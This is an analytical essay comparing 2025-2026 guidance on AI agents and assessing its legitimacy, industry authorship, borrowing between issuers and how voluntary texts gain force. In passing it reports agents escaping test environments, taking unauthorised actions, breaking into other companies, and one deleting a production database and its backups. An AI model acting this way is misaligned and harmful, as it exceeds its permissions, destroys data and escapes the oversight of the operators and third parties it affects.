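The Five Eyes guidance and version 1.5 of Singapore's framework probably disagree about payments because of who issued them. Both appeared in May 2026, so the state of the technology can't explain the difference. People blame a cyber security agency for a breach it failed to warn about, but rarely for the money a company could have saved with an agent. IMDA, which issued Singapore's framework, helps to develop the country's digital industry as well as regulating parts of it, and presents good risk management as a way to adopt agents with greater confidence. Companies that already use agents supplied the framework's case studies.

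A cyber security agency can reach a different position from that of the Five Eyes agencies. Singapore's agency contributed to IMDA's framework and took part in the test of agents with Google.

NSA and CISA co-wrote both the Five Eyes guidance and the October practices. In May, they told organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. In October, they gave advice on running highly capable agents, some with reduced safeguards, through long tasks with little supervision. The documents' different purposes explain this difference much better than their issuers do, or any change in the agencies' attitude to risk, which hadn't relaxed in those five months. A developer has to test a dangerous agent to find out what it does, while a company that makes furniture can decide not to buy one.

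How much trouble issuers expect from agents depends partly on when they wrote their guidance. The October practices tell operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. That advice was easier to write after several agents escaped from their test environments over the summer. But the Berkeley team had already recommended in February that some agents be treated as untrusted, so the summer's incidents strengthened an existing worry.

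Comparing two versions of the same document best shows the effect of time, since the issuer and purpose stay the same. Between January and May, IMDA added risks from several agents working together, risk factors for agents from outside suppliers, measurements of human approval, and advice on managing changes to a running system. These additions may reflect comments from companies as much as new events.

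Parts of a single document can also differ in age. ASD's ACSC and its partners say in their main text that OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications may miss threats specific to agents, but their reading list includes OWASP's later list for agents, which addresses that gap. They may have drafted that passage before the later list came out in December 2025 and not revised it. A reader who relies on the main text alone would underestimate what OWASP offers.

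### Borrowing and what agreement is worth

All six issuers favour some limit on what an agent can access. This follows the principle of least privilege, which dates from computer security research in the 1970s and means giving a person or program only the access a task needs. The issuers' agreement therefore mainly reflects a shared tradition, and does not amount to six separate tests of the principle on agents. The advice is probably still sound, because the principle has a long record with ordinary software.

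Company advice also enters government guidance. The annex of further resources in IMDA's framework has 51 entries, counting repeats. Companies, including consultancies, wrote 32 of them. Google wrote five, and Microsoft and IBM wrote four each. Of the other 19, five come from OWASP, where many contributors work for security vendors, five from Singapore's own agencies, and one from a university.

An entry in a reading list doesn't prove that IMDA copied from that source. Footnotes are better evidence because they belong to particular passages. IMDA's advice to give agents only the tools they need has a footnote to an article by PwC. PwC also supplied one of the framework's case studies and appears in the acknowledgements. So when IMDA agrees with PwC, a PwC client isn't getting a fully independent second opinion.

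IMDA's annex and the Five Eyes reading list both include OWASP's agent list, so agreement among the three about how attackers exploit agents may partly reflect OWASP's work. IMDA's and Berkeley's scales of autonomy also seem to share an origin. IMDA credits its scale to a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, and a person only observes at the top level of both scales.

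Some documents overlap because the same people or agencies were involved. The Berkeley agent profile shares most of its authors with the general-purpose profile by Barrett and colleagues, and both build on NIST's AI RMF. The October practices draw on NIST's earlier guidance on incidents and on a report about protecting access tokens that NIST wrote with CISA, according to ExecutiveGov. The May and October recommendations of least privilege both come from NSA and CISA.

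Borrowing saves work and gives companies fewer sets of terms to learn. But an issuer that copies a control without testing it also copies any mistake in it, and each further copy makes the mistake look better established. Issuers can make overlaps easier to see by matching their guidance to important standards and regulations, as Barrett and colleagues did in a separate document.

Someone comparing documents can trace each control by adding a column that records the earliest text containing it and whether any later issuer tested it. Most controls for the purchasing agent would come from old texts, and no later issuer would have tested them.

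The warning about human approval is an exception. Anthropic noticed that people using Claude Code had stopped paying attention to repeated approval requests. IMDA reports that GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, found in a staged rollout of programming agents that constant requests burdened its developers, and let some commands run in a closed environment without approval. The two observations aren't completely separate, because GovTech started with two other products but added Claude Code in April 2026. But they come from different organisations, and their agreement gives the furniture maker good reason to expect its manager to stop reading the requests too, and to reserve approval for payments that could seriously hurt the company.

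## How to judge whether the guidance is legitimate

Few issuers have tested the controls they recommend for agents, so readers often have to judge a text on other grounds, such as who wrote it and how. Political scientists have developed criteria of this kind for governments. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, distinguishes input legitimacy from output legitimacy. Decisions have the first if they express what the people they govern want, and the second if they serve those people's common interest. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the decision-making process.

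Scharpf was writing about decisions that a state can enforce, and about why people should obey the ones they dislike. NIST's tenets on agent identity are voluntary, so they need less justification than a statute, though they need more than they otherwise would once a court, an insurer or a large customer treats them as a rule.

The examples below apply the tests to one text from each kind of issuer: Anthropic's 2025 framework for agents, NIST's identity tenets, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk, and UC Berkeley's agent profile.

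### Who had a say

In a democracy, input comes mainly from elections, and Schmidt counts consulting interest groups as throughput. But people hardly ever vote on guidance for agents, so they can usually influence it only by taking part in producing it. It therefore makes sense to count participation as input, as Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond do in *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026), a study of the protocols that connect agents to tools.

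The acknowledgements, the call for comments and any law behind the text should help to answer these questions:

- Did an elected body ask for the text?
- Could outsiders comment before the issuer adopted it, and how long did they have?
- Do the contributors include people whom a failing agent would harm, or only those who sell and use agents?
- Which passages changed because of a comment?

The question about harm reflects one of Scharpf's main concerns. When Germany's central bank set interest rates, it could affect unemployment in France, where nobody had voted for its policy. Similarly, an agent that escapes from one company's test and breaks into another company harms people who had no say in the test.

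The EU code does best on input. The AI Act calls for the code, and a wide range of participants could comment on three drafts, though model providers had better access to the drafters. NIST's tenets come close, since anyone could respond to the concept paper for eight weeks and the scope later grew to include consumers. But NIST asked people to answer questions, so they could describe their worries without being able to check how NIST would deal with them.

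The evidence for ISO/IEC 23894's legitimacy is mixed. National bodies from many countries vote on ISO/IEC standards, but taking part is expensive. It can also be hard to find out who the experts work for, as the dispute over the membership of Europe's JTC 21 shows.

The Berkeley profile and Anthropic's framework are weak on input. Six researchers wrote the profile with help from reviewers, and Anthropic mentions no outside contributors. This weakness matters little as long as organisations are free to ignore both texts.

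### How the drafters worked

In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, Schmidt and Wood (2019) judge a process by four criteria. Accountability means that decision-makers explain what they did and that somebody can reward or punish them for it. Transparency means that outsiders can see the process and the decisions. Openness means that people can reach the decision-makers, and inclusiveness means that those who do represent a balanced range of interests. Schmidt also uses a more technical criterion, efficacy, which means working competently and without needless delay.

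If participation counts as input, these questions remain for throughput:

- Who drafted the text, who approved it, and what interests have they declared?
- Can outsiders read the drafts and the comments?
- Does the issuer explain why it rejected the main requests?
- Who can overrule or replace the people responsible?
- Did the text come out in time to be useful?

Transparency is not the same as accountability. Schmidt and Wood point out that an institution can disclose everything without any consequences for the people in charge, and that a mass of documents can leave citizens less informed.

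ISO committees, which write standards such as ISO/IEC 23894, have to answer every comment. That is more accountability than most issuers of voluntary guidance offer, but the public can't normally see the answers.

Outsiders know who chaired the work on the EU code and can read the drafts, and the European Parliament can question the Commission about the result. But without a list of requests and decisions, outsiders can't tell what the providers' workshops changed. NIST says who wrote its tenets and has published a summary of the comments, but a summary doesn't explain why the writers rejected a request. All three texts therefore get a mixed verdict on throughput, for different reasons.

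The Berkeley profile does somewhat better. Its authors are known, most of them had written a similar profile before, and it came out months before most government texts on agents. Nobody outside the centre can overrule them, but they also can't require anyone to follow the profile.

Anthropic's framework is weak on legitimacy because it doesn't name its authors or anyone who approved it. To the company's credit, its follow-up eight months later explained what it had learned.

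### Whether the text solves the problem

Efficient drafters can still produce bad advice, and slow ones can produce good advice, as Schmidt (2019) notes in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* These questions are about the results:

- Does the text cover the kind of agent the reader has?
- What result would show that the advice had failed?
- Has anyone followed it and reported failures as well as successes?
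- Did those who followed it suffer less harm than similar organisations that didn't?

Anthropic has some direct evidence from Claude Code, such as evidence that users pay little attention to approval requests, but it comes from the company itself and covers only part of the framework. NIST still has to test its tenets in demonstrations. The Berkeley team draws on published research about how models behave, not on a trial of the profile in companies that use agents.

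ISO/IEC 23894 predates most AI agents, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a study of the AI Act, concludes that existing standards don't yet adequately reflect what is distinctive about agents. A company applying these standards to agents would therefore have to work out much of the detail itself.

The EU code is the hardest to judge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and in 2026 all three disclosed that their agents had taken unauthorised actions. These incidents don't prove that the code failed, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

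### Why a total score would mislead

| Text | Input | Throughput | Output for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Weak | Weak | Some evidence, from the company |
| NIST's identity tenets | Fairly strong | Mixed | Too early to tell |
| EU code of practice | Strong | Mixed | Unclear |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Mixed | Mixed | Doubtful |
| Berkeley profile | Weak | Fairly strong | Untested in use |

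Adding these verdicts up as points would be misleading, because the tests affect one another. Schmidt argues that good results can make up for little participation, and that strong participation can make people accept a policy that works badly. A good process can't make up for a lack of either, but corruption or other failures of process can discredit both. The European Commission under Jacques Santer resigned in 1999 over nepotism and abusive contracts, and the scandal overshadowed the Commission's achievements.

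Suppose one text scores 2 out of 10 for input, 10 for throughput and 3 for output, while another scores 7, 1 and 7. Both total 15. The first is very well documented, but few people wanted it and it hardly works. The second looks useful, but if its drafters hid their interests, a reader should also doubt the evidence behind its input and output scores.

How much each test matters also depends on who is using the guidance. A company choosing controls for its own agent can care mostly about output, but a government that wants to make the same text compulsory needs much better input.

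Some scholars doubt that throughput deserves its own test. Schmidt and Wood discuss two critics. Steffek argues that throughput adds nothing of substance to input and output, and doubts that people's discontent with the EU is really about procedure. Parker argues that deliberation that has to end in consensus always excludes someone. Schmidt and Wood accept that good procedure is never sufficient, and warn against using their criteria as a checklist. But they think process matters most where results will stay uncertain for a long time. This applies to guidance for agents, because a reader can examine how an issuer produced its guidance as soon as it is published, but may wait years to learn whether the advice prevents harm.

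### Should the people who build agents write the rules?

Supporters of industry authorship argue that developers know the systems and can keep up with them, while governments can't. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of the US agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, which lacks money and uses outdated computer systems even though the controls have often had support from both parties. Ball also expects companies to share sensitive information more readily with a neutral private body than with a regulator that might use it against them.

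The history of the internet supports the argument about speed. In the 1980s, ISO and an international telecoms body developed network standards called OSI, with backing from European authorities and large manufacturers. Bucknall and colleagues describe how committees tried to specify everything before working versions existed, which made the standards too complicated to implement easily. The engineers behind the rival internet protocols insisted on working software. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were organising their work by email over the internet protocols that OSI was supposed to replace.

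But those engineers had given security a low priority, and internet users suffered the consequences for decades. Ball also concedes that regulators tend to defer to companies that know more than they do, and notes that the British and American AI safety institutes managed to hire capable experts. Ball proposes that several competing private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that volunteer, rather than having developers write their own rules. In return, those developers would get protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

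In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that companies whose rules shape what millions of people can say and do exercise public authority that the public never gave them. Abiri's main evidence is social media, which gave far more people a way to publish but still provoked conflict over who had the right to set the rules. Meta responded with its Oversight Board. In Abiri's view, such procedures can justify how Meta moderates posts, but not its power to moderate them. If that's right, an AI developer can't make its guidance legitimate just by adding an appeals process.

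Other critics doubt that companies can be trusted to assess themselves. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) recalls that Meta repeatedly assured regulators about privacy before the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) found that participants in a US Senate subcommittee's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that an industry is more likely to capture its regulator when it knows more than the regulator does. Regulators who rely on developers for their greater knowledge therefore risk being captured by them.

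#### What companies contribute in consultations

Public consultations suggest that groups outside industry also have relevant evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses submitted 709 of these comments, more than any other group. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses.

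Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information. Their results also weaken the claim that only companies have something to teach. But counting citations misses first-hand knowledge, since a developer that describes how its own agent escaped has no source to cite. The researchers also left out more than 10,000 short comments, most of them from individuals, and didn't measure whether any comment changed a final text. They mention Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

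#### The case of MCP

When a company's text becomes widely used, the company may transfer it to a foundation. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to tools, in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it within months. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI, Google and other companies.

Bucknall and colleagues examined the foundation's charter. Companies hold all eight places in the top tier of membership, and each appoints one person to the governing board. The next tier shares a single seat, and the lower tiers have none. Two lead maintainers have final authority over MCP for life, and only they can propose changes to how it is governed. Anyone can contribute, which helps input legitimacy, and the work is public, which helps throughput legitimacy, but contributors can't remove the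 leaders.

At the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains most internet protocols, ten randomly chosen contributors appoint many of the leaders, and a petition by 20 participants can start a process to remove a leader. Despite this openness, the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts from 2010 to 2019.

A defender of MCP could say that a fast-growing project needs a few people in charge, who can impose security from the top. Critics are also free to copy the code and start a rival. Bucknall and colleagues reply that most of the arrangements have no end date, and that a rival would struggle because its likely backers already support MCP. They don't accuse anyone of abusing this power.

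A dispute in April 2026 shows why it matters who assigns responsibility for safeguards. The security firm OX Security reported that MCP's official software passes certain commands to a computer without checking them. Anthropic replied that developers who build applications on MCP are responsible for checking them. One proposed fix would have stopped every existing tool server of this type from starting until its developer adapted it. Anthropic's position is defensible, but the people whose data an attacker might steal had no part in deciding who should be responsible.

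#### Who should decide what

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) seek a middle way between government regulation and self-regulation, although Hadfield had a position at OpenAI and Clark works at Anthropic. They argue that legislatures lack technical knowledge, and that relying too much on self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to democratic demands. They propose that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators. A later version (2026) calls the two problems a technical deficit in regulation and a democratic deficit in industry standards. American finance offers a rough precedent. According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, FINRA, a private body, makes and enforces rules for brokers under a federal agency's supervision.

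Separating technical questions from questions about who should bear a risk makes much of the dispute easier to resolve. A developer may be the only one who knows how quickly it can detect that an agent has broken into another company. But that expertise gives the developer no special claim to decide how long the other company should have to wait for a warning. Speed is a good reason to let developers publish guidance first, as long as somebody else can change it later.

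### Do organisations follow voluntary guidance, and does it help?

The available figures on agents come mostly from surveys. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Yet nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. The surveys covered different people and different questions, but the gap suggests that some insurers are too optimistic.

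In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 65% of enterprises reported at least one incident involving an agent, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* The survey shows that incidents are common, though the alliance sells training in how to deal with them. It doesn't show whether companies that followed guidance had fewer. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar companies that did and didn't follow a piece of guidance, and allow for careful companies being more likely both to follow it and to notice incidents.

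IT Brew also reports that in May, an agent at PocketOS, a software company, ran into a problem with its credentials and deleted a production database along with the backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to delete things without asking. The Five Eyes agencies and IMDA both recommend human approval for actions like this. This familiar advice would have helped PocketOS, but it protects only companies that act on it.

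Cybersecurity has a longer record, which is useful for comparison but isn't evidence about agents. HTTPS, which encrypts the connection to a website, became a standard in 2000. Bucknall and colleagues report that half of the most popular websites still didn't use it by default in 2017, because certificates cost money and were hard to install. It became widespread after a new service made certificates free and easy to get, browsers began warning users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required HTTPS on federal websites. DNSSEC, which protects the internet's address book against forgery, dates from 2005, and its adoption is still below 10%.

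Guidance on agents may spread faster than DNSSEC did. A company that limits its own agent's permissions benefits immediately, even if nobody else does the same, whereas some network protections are worth little until many others adopt them. But the history of HTTPS suggests that issuers should also work on the software companies use to build agents, because a safe default there could protect more companies than another document.

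There is less evidence on whether cybersecurity guidance reduces harm. The British government reports that organisations with the controls from its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92% fewer insurance claims. This suggests the controls help, but organisations that choose such a scheme are probably more careful to begin with, which would explain part of the difference.

### How voluntary texts gain force

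Large buyers and supervisors can make voluntary guidance hard to ignore. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises financial institutions to comment on NIST's work on agents early, before it influences procurement requirements and supervisory actions. Similarly, the payment card industry required HTTPS for transactions long before most websites used it.

Insurers can have a similar effect. Many existing policies cover losses from agents only because nobody thought to exclude them, which insurers call silent cover. Trout and colleagues report that insurers have begun to exclude these losses. If insurers then cover only agents that meet a standard such as AIUC-1, whoever writes the standard helps decide who can get insurance.

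Legislators can go further and give a private text legal effect. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses a bill that would have given civil immunity for harm caused by AI certified by a private body that the state's attorney general had designated. SB 53, a California law, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and holds them legally accountable to their own commitments, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). Legal accountability makes a company's commitments more credible but also gives it a reason to commit to less.

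Courts may use guidance to decide whether a company took reasonable care. A 2018 Ohio law gives businesses a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Without a law like this, following common practice helps a company's defence but doesn't guarantee that it will win. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug companies didn't supply radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A company that deploys an AI agent could likewise lose a case even if it followed guidance its whole industry accepted.

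These legal effects also reach people who never chose to follow the text. Under a bill like SB 813, if a certified agent lost someone's savings, that person might be unable to sue the developer, even though they had no say in the certification. The text would then bind them much as a law does, and Scharpf's question about what could oblige them to accept it would fully apply.

An issuer can't always foresee such uses, so the body that gives a text new authority should check how it was made. The Berkeley profile is a reasonable source of advice for a company, even without a public mandate. A legislature that wanted to make following it a defence in court should first publish it for comment, hear from people harmed by agents, and specify which version applies, so that later updates don't change the law.
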